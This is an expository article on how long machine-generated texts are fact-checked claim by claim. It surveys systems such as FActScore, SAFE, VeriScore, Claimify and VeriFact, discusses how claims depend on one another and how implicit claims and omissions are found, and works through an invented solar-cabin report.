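# Verifying how claims depend on each other and whether steps are in order in long machine-generated texts

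## How claim-by-claim checking works and what it assumes

Claim-by-claim checking tests whether a long text written by a language model is true. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, call it the dominant framework for checking long model-written answers. A program splits the text into claims, which are statements that can be true or false by themselves, and finds evidence for each one. A verifier, which can be a person, a language model or some other program, judges each claim alone. The program then adds up the results.

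Checkers split long texts into claims because such texts are rarely all right or all wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), the paper that gave the method its present form, found that 40% of the sentences in biographies by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. A single verdict on the whole page or on each sentence hides that mixture. But splitting also makes it harder to see errors in how claims relate to each other. For example, a conclusion may rest on a false statement three paragraphs earlier, or correct instructions may come in an order that cannot work.

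### The procedure

One sentence from the *FActScore* data illustrates the steps. A model wrote that the singer Ylona Garcia "has since appeared in various TV shows" and named three of them.

The program first splits the sentence into claims. This one yields eight, including that Garcia has appeared in various TV shows, that she has appeared in *ASAP*, that *ASAP* is a TV show, and that she has appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*.

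The next step is decontextualization, rewriting a claim so that someone can understand and check it without the surrounding text. For example, "She has appeared in *ASAP*" is useless as a search query until "she" is changed to "Ylona Garcia".

The program then retrieves evidence, either from a fixed source such as Wikipedia or from a web search with the claim as the query. The verifier reads the claim alongside the retrieved passages and labels it, usually as "supported" or "not supported". The second label can cover both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it leaves unresolved. In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had annotators compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42% or so. They merged the inconclusive claims with the contradicted ones, so the "not supported"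 claims in these scores are mostly ones for which the search found nothing decisive.

The last step is the score. In its simplest form it is the supported share:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

The annotators found four of the eight claims about Garcia supported, so the sentence scores 50%.

A model can raise the share of supported claims by writing very little, so later systems combine this share with a measure of how much the text contains. The usual combined score, F1@K, sets a target of K supported claims. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of recall and the supported share. If K is 16, a text with ten claims, eight of them supported, has a share of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of about 0.62.

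### From FActScore to the systems of 2026

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and checked the results against Wikipedia. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search engine PerplexityAI 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team built an automatic checker, whose best variants came within 2 points of the score from human checking for each system.

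But that figure describes totals, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. The variant whose estimate differed from ChatGPT's true score by 0.4 points had an F1 of only 70.5 (out of 100) at identifying which facts were unsupported. This hardly matters for ranking models, but it matters a good deal for finding out what else in a text depends on a faulty fact.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE replaced the fixed reference with live web search and introduced the F1@K metric. It also added steps to rewrite vague claims and discard those irrelevant to the question.

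Song and colleagues objected that both predecessors treat everything in a text as checkable, including opinions, advice and figures of speech. Their system, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states that can be checked against evidence. It also gives the extracting model up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after, to make the claims self-contained. Three annotators preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgments.

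In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) show where these pipelines fail. They checked one SAFE run on a 19-sentence answer by hand and counted 39 faulty cases against 57 extracted claims. Some claims were uncheckable ("The implications are significant"), many repeated one another, and a few that should have been extracted were missing. They blame the design for most of this, because a program that extracts claims from one sentence at a time cannot detect that the next sentence repeats the point or that a claim is spread over several sentences.

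They also found that earlier systems gave the verifier too little evidence. The search snippets averaged about 24 words, while the full web pages averaged about 7,000. One test claim was that the global smartphone market grew 27% a year from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's snippets gave growth rates only for other periods, and it returned "not enough evidence". A full page contained the sales figures for every year, which refuted the claim.

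FaStfact extracts claims from long chunks of text and reads whole pages, but skips the search when the model is already confident of a verdict. On 400 answers, the human reference score was 0.792, compared with 0.780 from FaStfact, 0.899 from VeriScore and 0.960 from SAFE. The comparison somewhat favors FaStfact, because the annotators produced the reference by correcting its output. Still, the scores from the older systems, VeriScore and SAFE, are far too high by that reference, and the reasons for this are plausible.

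Splitting a text into claims can cause problems, but current models rarely make crude mistakes. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of its authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the original and 13 that made no sense without their context.

The 2026 systems mostly change how much text the verifier sees. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *ElementCheck* that splitting sentences adds noise, so their program judges most sentences whole. It examines a sentence's parts only when the structure is complicated, which it estimates from a graph linking the people, things and dates in the sentence. The graph covers only that sentence and has no arrows from one claim to another.

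*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) checks claims in deep research reports, the long syntheses that search-equipped models write on specialist questions. Older pipelines, including SAFE and VeriScore, judged between 52.5% and 58.5% of the test claims correctly. The paper's own agent uses the same underlying model but reads the whole report for context and queries full documents over several rounds. It judged 83.4% correctly. The agent had also proposed labels while the benchmark was being built, which may have favored it, though a 25-point gap is hard to explain by that alone. Specialists working unaided also found the claims difficult, getting 60.8% right on a hidden set with known answers.

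Reading the whole report helps the agent understand what a claim means, but the agent still gives one verdict per claim. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also works this way. Its agent checked statements, including uncited ones, in 900 reports from nine commercial systems. Each system's score is simply the percentage of its statements that the agent judged correct, and the best system scored 82.3%.

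### The independence assumption

*FActScore* rests on three stated assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim weighs the same, and the source does not conflict with itself. None of these concerns the relation of one claim to another. That assumption stayed implicit until Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, wrote it out. They took it from work by Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), who raise the accuracy of model answers by deleting low-confidence claims. Let $Y$ be the text, $S(Y)$ the set of claims it splits into, and $C_{\text{true}}$ the reference knowledge, for instance Wikipedia or a textbook. Then:

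$$Y \text{ is factual} \iff \text{for every claim } y \in S(Y),\; C_{\text{true}} \Rightarrow y$$

A text counts as factual if and only if each of its claims, taken alone, follows from the reference knowledge. A percentage score allows partial credit but still treats the claims as independent, because each of the $n$ claims adds either $1/n$ or nothing to the score, regardless of how the other claims are judged.

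Assuming that claims are independent is reasonable for a list of facts about a person. A wrong birth year, for example, doesn't make the person's profession or prizes wrong. Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may suit tasks of pure recall, and give biographies as an example.

Even in the biographies, some claims depended on others. Two of the eight claims about Garcia are that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show and that *Wansapanataym Presents* is a TV show. They appear in her biography only because the model had claimed, without support, that she was in those programs. The annotators marked such claims "irrelevant", a label they also used for material unconnected with the request. They gave this label to 14% of InstructGPT's facts. Few of these were unconnected with the request, so most depended on an unsupported claim. The label did not affect the score. InstructGPT's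 42.5% can be reproduced only by keeping the irrelevant facts in the denominator; excluding them would give about 49.5%. The automatic version drops the label and classifies each claim only as true or false.

Min and colleagues also noticed that facts late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones, for all three systems. They say the likely causes are that training data repeats basics such as nationality more often and that early errors lead to later ones. A score that treats claims as independent cannot distinguish between these causes.

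Outside recall, the equivalence fails in both directions. A sound text can contain claims that do not follow from the reference knowledge alone. In a worked solution to a mathematics problem, for example, the value of an unknown follows from the question and the earlier lines, not from a textbook. A text can also be unsound even though every claim in it passes. Rubin-Toles and colleagues show a solution that computes the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the results equal. A filter that judged each claim separately deleted the second computation but kept the step that sets "these" equal. Each remaining line passed on its own, but the argument was missing a step it needed. Their standard requires each claim to be deducible from the question, the reference knowledge and the claims before it.

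Claim-by-claim checking misses four things: implicit claims, the order of events, the order of steps, and dependency.

An implicit claim is something the text does not state but needs, takes for granted or leads the reader to believe. The splitter extracts only what the text states, so implicit claims never reach the verifier. Min and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, warning that their score may not suit writing that contains implicit deception.

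Claim-by-claim checking loses the order of events because a set of claims has no order. Suppose an account reports a minister's resignation and then a newspaper's investigation, when the investigation was published first. Both claims are true, so both pass, but a reader will get the wrong idea of why the minister left.

In instructions, the order of steps may be most of the content. One of the claims that Wan and colleagues found missing from SAFE's list was about the order of steps. The answer described how an online shop moderates its products, first by automated screening and then by human review. The description ran over many sentences, and SAFE, which extracts claims one sentence at a time, never produced the claim that the process has these two steps.

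A claim depends on its premises, which are the other claims needed to justify it. A dependency graph shows each claim as a point, with arrows from each premise to the claims that depend on it. The graph of a biography has few arrows, while that of a report arguing for a recommendation has many, and they tend to converge on the recommendation.

### The cabin report

Take an invented case. Someone who owns a remote cabin with solar panels and a battery asks a language model whether the cabin also needs a generator. The invented report contains these claims:

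- **C1:** The refrigerator draws 60 W on average.
- **C2:** So it uses 1.44 kWh a day.
- **C3:** The battery holds 2.4 kWh of usable energy.
- **C4:** So the battery runs it for 40 hours.
- **C5:** The longest sunless spell is 36 hours.
- **C6:** So no generator is needed.

The arithmetic is right. A steady 60 W uses 1.44 kWh in 24 hours, so 2.4 kWh lasts 40 hours, which is more than 36. C1 is a premise of C2, so the dependency graph has an arrow from C1 to C2, and every other "so" in the list marks at least one more arrow. A checker who looks up the refrigerator's real consumption will find that C1 is wrong, and must then work out what that means for the other claims.

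## Splitting a text into claims that can be checked

Checking a text claim by claim requires deciding how large a claim should be. In the invented cabin report, C3 could stay whole ("The battery holds 2.4 kWh of usable energy") or become two claims, that the cabin has a battery and that it holds 2.4 kWh. Such decisions can change the result even when the text and the evidence stay the same. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) scored one collection of machine-written biographies with nine combinations of splitting, rewriting and checking, and the average share of supported claims ranged from 33.0% to 61.5%.

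### How small a claim should be

Early systems aimed for atomic claims, each carrying a single piece of information. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that such splitting has no natural stopping point. In their example, the claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban divides easily into one claim per state, but a splitter can go on to produce the claims that some state has banned plastic bags, that California has banned something, and that California exists. The last of these is true whether or not anyone banned plastic bags, so checking it wastes a search and counting it inflates the score.

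They also point to earlier studies in which smaller claims did not consistently improve fact-checking. So they leave atomicity out and judge a split by three tests:

- Entailment: if the text is true, every extracted claim must be true as well.
- Coverage: the claims capture everything checkable in the text and leave out what nobody can check, such as opinions.
- Decontextualization: each claim carries enough of its context to get the right verdict.

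A splitter might turn the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" into two claims, "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes". The sentence entails both claims, but they fail on coverage because they include an opinion and omit both numbers.

The usual way to test decontextualization is to ask people whether a claim makes sense alone. Metropolitansky and Larson consider this too subjective and give an example of it failing. A sentence reports that, on a podcast episode about electric vehicles, John Smith supported government regulations. The splitter returns "John Smith supports government regulations", which anyone can understand. But a search may find that he opposes healthcare regulation, and the verifier will then mark a correct sentence false. The test can also reject a claim that is clear enough to check. "The court"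 sounds vague in a claim about the decision to halt the Florida recount and secure Bush's presidency, but only one court fits that description.

Their own test is therefore based on the verdict. A model writes the fullest version of the claim that the context allows. The checker then searches for evidence on the short and full versions separately and compares the results. Missing context counts as a fault if it changes the verdict, or if the evidence found for the short version does not support the full one.

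Metropolitansky and Larson applied the tests to four splitters, including their own system, Claimify. They used 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot and ran every splitter with the same underlying model. DnD is the splitter from *DnDScore*.

| Splitter | Claims tested | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable content captured | Uncheckable content left out | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
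| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |

VeriScore extracts little that it shouldn't, but it misses almost half of the verifiable content. DnD extracts nearly everything, including opinions, but about one in nine of its claims does not follow from the text. If such a claim is false, it counts against the writer even though the splitter introduced it. Claimify has the best balance, but its creators also designed the tests, and the model that split the texts also did most of the judging.

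The four systems barely differ in the last column, and I worry less about their ranking there than about the fact that all of them fail on about a fifth of their claims.

With Google as the search engine, restoring the context reversed the verdict on 11.5% to 13% of the claims, depending on the splitter. Another 8% to 10% passed both with and without the context, but the evidence for the version without context did not support the full version.

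Claimify also differs from the others in that it drops an ambiguous sentence, including any clear parts, if the surrounding text doesn't settle the meaning. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. Dropping such sentences avoids checking something the writer may not have meant, but a checker should list them as unchecked. Claimify puts any context it adds in square brackets, so a verifier can see which words were inferred.

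### Conditions and links that disappear

Coverage should in principle preserve the words that connect claims, but splitters often drop them. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an answer about the price of gold. The answer said that the price could fall by 20% to 50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared. SAFE extracted "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more". Without the condition, the hypothetical reads almost like a forecast. The answer also used "making" to express a causal relation, which none of SAFE's claims included.

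They call the first kind of fault an incomplete fact and the second a missing fact. Splitting can easily drop words such as "because" and "therefore" in the same way. If a text says that sales fell because a factory closed, a splitter may return "Sales fell" and "The factory closed". Both can be true while the explanation is false, and the explanation is never checked. In the invented cabin report, the "so" in C6 is also lost, leaving "No generator is needed" with no sign that it depends on the battery outlasting the sunless spell. Recovering all such links as a graph is a separate task, but a splitter can at least keep the ones that the text states explicitly.

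To see how common these faults are, four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers by two models. They found 12.68% incomplete. Of these, 51% had lost a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous reference, and 6% left out one side of a comparison. For example, "The Intel i7 4770k is an older processor" omits what it is older than. On average, SAFE extracted 24.5 facts per answer and missed 1.24.

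Checking only whether each claim makes sense on its own would miss some of these faults. The claim about gold makes sense on its own but misstates the answer.

VeriFact, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, adds a repair step after SAFE splits a text into claims. A simple program compares the claims with the original text and marks any wording they leave out. Three language models then look for relations of time or cause in the marked wording, and for claims that lack context. A single model agreed poorly with the annotators, so the system acts on any problem that at least one of the three flags. This caught 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing ones. A model then fills in the incomplete claims and writes new ones for the missing relations.

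On answers chosen because they had many such faults, the repair reduced incomplete claims from SAFE's 56.7% to 22.5%, and missing facts from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer. GPT-4o counted the faults using the same instructions VeriFact uses to find them, and it is also one of VeriFact's three models. That gives VeriFact an advantage, but probably not a decisive one, since a version without GPT-4o still reduced incomplete claims to 26.3%. A rival system that extracts fewer, longer claims had only 0.51 missing facts per answer, because splitting a text into longer claims breaks fewer of the connections between facts.

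When annotators completed the faulty claims by hand and ran them through the same verifier, 24.9% of the claims received a different label. Fewer claims were labeled supported and more were labeled contradicted, so the incomplete claims had made the models look more accurate than they were on these answers.

### Small claims and self-contained claims

Writing lost context back into each claim can recombine facts that splitting was meant to separate. Wanner and colleagues give the example of a sentence that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. The splitter extracts "He was a director", which is true but useless for a search. Adding context turns it into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false. The verifier rejects the claim because of the added words, and the true part gets no credit.

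If a program instead adds context to whole sentences before splitting them, it produces repeated claims. When the added context identifies Tarantino as an American filmmaker in two sentences, each sentence yields that claim, and it counts twice. On the biographies, this order produced about 45 claims per text. After a filter removed duplicates and uninformative claims, about 24 remained, and the score fell from 44.6% to 40.9%.

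When added context changed the verdict on a claim in these biographies, it usually changed it from "not supported" to "supported". This happened for 16.25% of the claims, and about half of those changes involved replacing a pronoun. The opposite happened with VeriFact, probably because the claims lacked a different kind of information. A verifier tends to reject "She has appeared in several television series" because it can't tell who "she" is, but it may accept a statement about gold that leaves out the condition under which it is true.

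Rewriting a claim can also hide an error. In the invented cabin report, C4 is the claim that the battery runs the refrigerator for 40 hours. A thorough rewriter might turn it into "A battery with 2.4 kWh of usable energy runs a refrigerator drawing 60 W for 40 hours". This arithmetic is correct even if C1 is wrong and the real refrigerator draws far more than 60 W, so the cabin's owner can no longer learn from checking the claim whether the battery will run the actual refrigerator for 40 hours.

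### Two people with the same name

Shared names cause a special difficulty because a text can merge two people into one and still consist of claims that each have support. Wanner and colleagues note that "Prince Daniel" may refer to, among others, a member of the Swedish royal family born in 1973 or Prince Daniel of Saxony, born in 1975. If a biography says that Prince Daniel belongs to the Swedish royal family and was born in 1975, a search for each claim can find a page that supports it, even though the man described doesn't exist.

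Adding context helps only if it identifies the same person in every claim. A rewriter might attach "of Saxony" to the birth year and "of Sweden" to the royal family, and both claims would then be true, but of different people. Metropolitansky and Larson warn about a related problem in an earlier rewriting method, which uses the model's own knowledge rather than the text to identify who a name refers to. They also show how a claim can get the right verdict from evidence about the wrong person. In their example, a sentence describes Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies, and the splitter returns "Miller has been described as an architect". The search finds a John Miller who designs buildings, and the claim passes.

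It is safest to identify the person a text is about before splitting it, and then to accept only evidence about that person. This is easy in the standard biography tests, because each text has one subject with a known Wikipedia article. News reports and research summaries mention many people and organizations, so the checker has to keep a list of identities and use it for every claim.

### Keeping the context without losing the detail

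Three recent systems try to resolve the conflict between keeping claims small and making them self-contained. DnDScore shows the verifier each claim both with and without added context, and asks for a verdict only on the small version. For example, one biography gave the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera the legal name of a different wrestler. The claim "He began his wrestling career" failed when it was rewritten to include that name, but passed when the verifier treated the name as background. Passing is the right verdict for that claim, but the false name will go unchecked unless it has a claim of its own.

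With the same splitter, showing the context raised the average score from 35.9% to 51.6%. Almost all the changed verdicts went from "not supported" to "supported". Wanner and colleagues defend the new verdicts with examples but do not compare them with human labels. Their verifier was a small model with 7 billion parameters, so the results may have been more sensitive to wording than a stronger model's.

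*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps context attached to the claim but scores it separately. It writes the core of a claim as a subject, a relation and an object, and adds qualifiers for context such as time, place, cause and sequence. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" becomes a core (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. The verifier receives all three parts together and marks which are wrong. If only the year is wrong, the claim gets two thirds of the credit, whereas a system that judges the claim as a whole would give it none.

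On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying model. VeriScore's differed by 8.7 to 9.0. The gain is small and depends on partial credit. When each TriQua claim had to pass or fail as a whole, the error rose to 9.2 to 10.1 points. The human scores are based on small facts, so a metric that also scores small parts has a natural advantage in matching them.

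TriQua did less well on short claims that come with their evidence. A model that judged each claim whole had a higher overall F1, with 86.2 against TriQua's 85.9 on one underlying model and 87.6 against 83.5 on another. Splitting adds chances to make a mistake, and wrongly rejecting one part causes the whole claim to be rejected. However, this test needed no search, and small claims may be more useful when the checker has to find the evidence.

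ElementCheck, by Wang and colleagues, checks most sentences whole and uses a graph of each sentence to identify the complicated ones. If the graph has separate pieces, or if its two most distant points are more than three links apart, the program checks the connections one by one. It then rewrites the doubtful parts as claims and searches again. With GPT-4o-mini, about 79% of sentences were checked whole.

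To test this, the team mapped human-labelled claims from the FaStFact benchmark back to their source sentences, which gave 5,020 sentences from 380 responses. They compared three systems on the 2,468 sentences that all three covered, using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each label. With three labels (supported, refuted, not enough evidence), ElementCheck scored 57.1%, VeriScore 51.8% and FaStFact 48.0%. When "refuted" and "not enough evidence" were merged, ElementCheck and VeriScore both scored about 74%. So whole sentences helped the verifier distinguish refuted statements from those without enough evidence, but did not help it distinguish supported statements from the rest.

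The second search matters more than these averages suggest. In a version that sent every sentence through the same procedure, ElementCheck caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences without the second search and 52% with it. A checker can easily accept a sentence that is mostly right. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* similarly found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences among methods that look for errors by comparing several answers to the same question. A whole sentence also preserves a "because" inside it, but not a link to the previous sentence.

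### Choosing the unit

A workable rule, which follows from Claimify's test of context, is that each claim should be the smallest piece of text whose verdict would stay the same if the rest of the passage were put back. Dates, conditions, comparisons and attributions stay with the claim when removing them could change the verdict. A stated link becomes a separate claim, so "sales fell because the factory closed" gives three claims: that sales fell, that the factory closed, and that the closure caused the fall. A single short statement is usually better left whole if the evidence is already at hand.

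Some signs of a bad split are visible in the list of claims. The splitter has lost the subject if a claim contains "she", "this method" or "the company" with nothing to refer to, and it has lost half the statement if a claim contains "older" or "more" without a comparison. Lost conditions are harder to spot because the claims still read well. To find them, the checker has to look in the original text for words such as "if", "unless", "because", "making" and "according to", and see whether any claim still contains what they expressed.

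A score that changes with the splitter is a warning sign, even if every claim looks fine. In *DnDScore*, rewriting the claims to include their context raised the average score from 33.0% to 46.0%, with the same number of claims and the same verifier. When two splitters produce scores that far apart on a text, it is useful to read the claims whose verdicts changed, because neither score can be trusted until someone knows why the verdicts changed.

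## Finding the claims a text implies but does not state

Even a good split yields only the claims that a text states. The implicit ones, which no splitter extracts, fall into four kinds:

- A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025), in *WILDCLAIMS*, reproduce a mock lawsuit that ChatGPT opened under Ontario's "Torture Act", which takes for granted that Ontario has such a law. It has none.
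- A suppressed premise is one that an inference needs but nobody states. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give the example of going from a forecast of rain to the advice to take an umbrella, which needs the premise that a forecast of rain is reason enough to take one.
- An implicature is a conclusion that the wording leads a reader to draw. Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, cite a Facebook post that Nancy Pelosi bought Tesla stock the day before President Biden signed an order on electric vehicles. It suggests insider trading, which fact-checkers found to be a false impression.
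- A misleading omission is a missing fact that would change what the reader concludes. An example in *Beware of deception* (2023) is the statement that electronic gadgets are mandatory for a census, which leaves out that the government will supply them.

The kinds overlap, but a checker has to look for them in different places. A presupposition usually leaves a trace in the wording. For example, "it is Keith who stunned Christina", a sentence discussed in *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (2025), presupposes that somebody stunned her. A suppressed premise is the unstated step between a claim and its conclusion. An implicature depends on how readers interpret the wording, and an omission usually shows up only when someone compares the text with an outside source.

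### Why extraction misses them

Under the extraction prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), a model must copy each claim exactly as written, without interpreting it or using outside knowledge. This is useful because a model that rewords claims may silently correct an implausible one, and the verifier then checks something the writer never wrote. But a model that only copies sentences cannot return claims that the text implies but does not state. The coverage test that Metropolitansky and Larson use to judge splitters doesn't detect these missing claims, because it compares the extracted claims with what the text states.

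Some implicit claims arise only when a reader puts two statements together. In one of the political claims that Chen and colleagues studied, Biden cited statistics that were each correct but covered different periods, so they were not directly comparable. Fact-checkers rated the whole claim half true, but a verifier that checks each statistic separately would find no error. Similarly, the order in which a text presents events can suggest that one caused another.

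The two statements may be in different texts. Joko and colleagues quote a conversation in which a user asks how English knights of the 14th century would have got on with samurai. ChatGPT's answer describes Bushido, the samurai code of honor. That description would probably pass a check on its own. But it implies that the code existed in the 14th century, and this claim needs checking too, although the century appears only in the user's question.

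Professional fact-checkers have long had a verdict for statements like these, but a score that counts supported claims has no equivalent. Selby (2011), in *Introducing, Mostly False*, announced that the American site PolitiFact would use "Mostly False" for a claim that has some truth in it but leaves out critical facts.

### The cabin report with every stated claim passing

Suppose that C1 to C5 in the invented cabin report all pass. The refrigerator, battery and weather are as described, and the verifier redoes the arithmetic and gets the same answers. The battery outlasts the 36-hour sunless spell by four hours, so C6, the claim that no generator is needed, seems to follow.

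But the report silently assumes that all the energy in the battery reaches the refrigerator. A battery supplies direct current. If the refrigerator runs on alternating current, as most household ones do, an inverter has to convert it, and some of the energy turns into heat on the way. With a loss of 15% (also an invented figure), the calculation becomes:

$$2.4 \text{ kWh} \times 0.85 = 2.04 \text{ kWh}, \qquad \frac{2.04 \text{ kWh}}{0.06 \text{ kW}} = 34 \text{ hours}$$

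The refrigerator stops two hours before the sun returns, so C6 fails. C4 also fails as a prediction about this cabin, although its arithmetic is correct. The verifier passed C4 because the report didn't mention losses.

Running the refrigerator for 36 hours takes 2.16 kWh, so C6 holds for any loss up to 10% and fails above that. With a 5% loss, the battery would last 38 hours and the recommendation would still be correct.

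C6 also depends on other unstated assumptions, such as that the battery is full when the sun disappears and that nothing else is running. The spare 0.24 kWh has to cover any error in these too. A 10 W internet router would use 0.36 kWh over the same 36 hours, which would make C6 false even without any conversion loss.

### Asking for the missing claims

An early method was to write out the questions a claim raises, including those it only implies. Chen and colleagues gave annotators 1,200 political claims, each with the paragraph in which PolitiFact justified its verdict. The annotators used that paragraph to infer the yes-or-no questions the fact-checkers must have answered. One question in the Pelosi case was whether the purchases were improper insider trading.

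In a sample of 100 claims, about a third of the questions were implied, meaning that nobody could have posed them from the claim's wording alone. Of these, 38.8% needed specialist knowledge, 37.6% needed background about the claim, 16.5% concerned what the speaker meant to suggest, and 7.1% concerned careless statistics, such as treating the highest number of gun deaths as the highest rate.

The team then trained a language model to write the questions. Given only the claim, it recovered 74% of the literal questions but just 18% of the implied ones. When it could also read PolitiFact's justification, it recovered 95% and 50%. The model was small even for 2022, so the 18% is probably a poor guide to current systems. The increase from 18% to 50% matters more, because it suggests that a checker often has to read the evidence before knowing what to ask. Chen and colleagues conclude that a checker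 should alternate between searching and writing questions. It would check the stated claims, read the search results, and only then list what the text implies and search again.

Another approach is to ask a model what a reader would infer. *CIG* (Chen, Lau and Frermann, 2026), which measures how much each remark adds to a public debate, prompts its extractor for explicit claims and also for "salient implicit claims a listener would confidently infer". The word "confidently" excludes remote possibilities. The prompt has two drawbacks for fact-checking. It does not have the extractor mark which claims are inferred, and it removes hedges, so "I feel that maybe the transport cost is too high" becomes "The transport cost is too high". A verifier could then reject an inferred or unhedged claim and attribute the error to a speaker who never stated it.

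De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) compared the inferences of people and models in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*. Two models, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini, each inferred as much as they could from 30 short sentences, then challenged their inferences one by one and discarded those they judged unsupported. The 280 people whose answers the team kept agreed with most of the remaining inferences but also proposed many that the models had missed. Missed inferences were a larger problem than invented ones in this test, but neither model is recent, and single sentences are much easier than long reports.

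For each surviving inference, the model also had to list the stated facts that explained it. De Santis and colleagues caution that this list is not a rigorous account of how the model reached the inference. A checker can still use it to reject an inference that the listed facts don't support.

Unstated premises allow a stricter test, because logic can show whether the claim follows once a proposed premise is added. Feng and Hunter gave a model, DeepSeek v3.2, the stated premise and the claim, and asked it for one to three short statements linking them. A program translated all of these into logical formulas, treating phrases with similar meanings as the same. A solver then checked whether the claim followed from the stated and generated premises, by testing whether those premises contradicted the claim's denial.

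They ran this on 250 items from each of two datasets, one of arguments and one of short stories, using only items in which the claim should follow:

| Premises added | Arguments: claim found to follow | Stories: claim found to follow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| The dataset's own premise | 29.2% | 52.0% |
| One generated statement | 48.0% | 62.4% |
| Three generated statements | 56.0% | 71.6% |

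The generated statements helped the solver far more than the datasets' own premises did, probably because the model wrote them to lead to the claim. For the same reason, the model may well write a plausible premise that leads to a false claim. In the invented cabin report, it might add "All the battery's energy reaches the refrigerator", after which C6 follows. A successful proof shows that the added premise is sufficient, but the checker still has to find out whether it is true.

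Feng and Hunter also asked the model for statements that led from the same premise to something that contradicted the claim or left it open. In one of their examples, the claim is that a large insect recently escaped, and the supporting statement is that torn webs result from trapped prey escaping. The rival statements are that a small insect fled and that wind tears spiderwebs. They used the rival statements as test material, but a checker can also search for weak points by asking the model what could explain the conclusion being false when every stated claim is true.

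For the cabin, the answers might include conversion losses, a second appliance, a battery that starts half full, and a sunless spell longer than any on record. The owner can look into each one. This question covers only assumptions that could make the recommendation wrong, whereas a general request for assumptions may return dozens, many of them trivial.

Collecting assumptions while a model is writing may be easier than finding them afterwards. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) has the model produce a program together with a list of the choices it made, such as those about data formats and error handling. In 180 pieces of model-written code, every task had at least two unstated assumptions, and the average was 3.8. Someone requesting a report could ask for a similar list, though it might be incomplete.

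### Finding what a writer left out

Omissions are harder to find because the text may contain no clue that anything is missing. In *RCMN* (2026), a benchmark of misleading public messages, models given only a claim and its context could often infer how readers were likely to interpret it. They were much less reliable at identifying how the claim misled, particularly when the misleading effect depended on omitted information.

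Most methods therefore bring in outside material. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) adds a system called TRACER to existing fact-checkers. TRACER matches the evidence to the claim, infers what the claim is meant to suggest, and estimates how much the hidden evidence would change that. It raised F1 on half-true claims by up to 16 points. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares a news article with other coverage, or has a model simulate the missing information when no other coverage is available. Simulation is riskier for fact-checking because the checker may fault a text for omitting something that never happened.

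*Latent Causal Void* (2026) writes out the missing fact as a sentence instead of only labeling the article as incomplete, so someone can check that sentence like any other claim.

A text can leave out something important and still look on topic. In *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews, misleading headlines still shared much of their framing with the full articles. The perspective or the implication was usually what differed, and the correction often restored the missing context. Similarly, a checker can open the sources a machine-written report cites and look for anything that would have changed its conclusion.

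*Beware of deception* defines a half-truth as an intentional omission. That makes sense for politicians, but a checker doesn't need to decide whether a language model intended the omission, because a missing fact misleads the cabin's owner just as much if the model left it out by accident.

### Where to stop

One objection is that unstated premises have no end. Lewis Carroll made the point in 1895 in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but asks why he must accept the conclusion Z that follows from them. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise again asks why he must accept Z. Achilles now needs a premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on forever.

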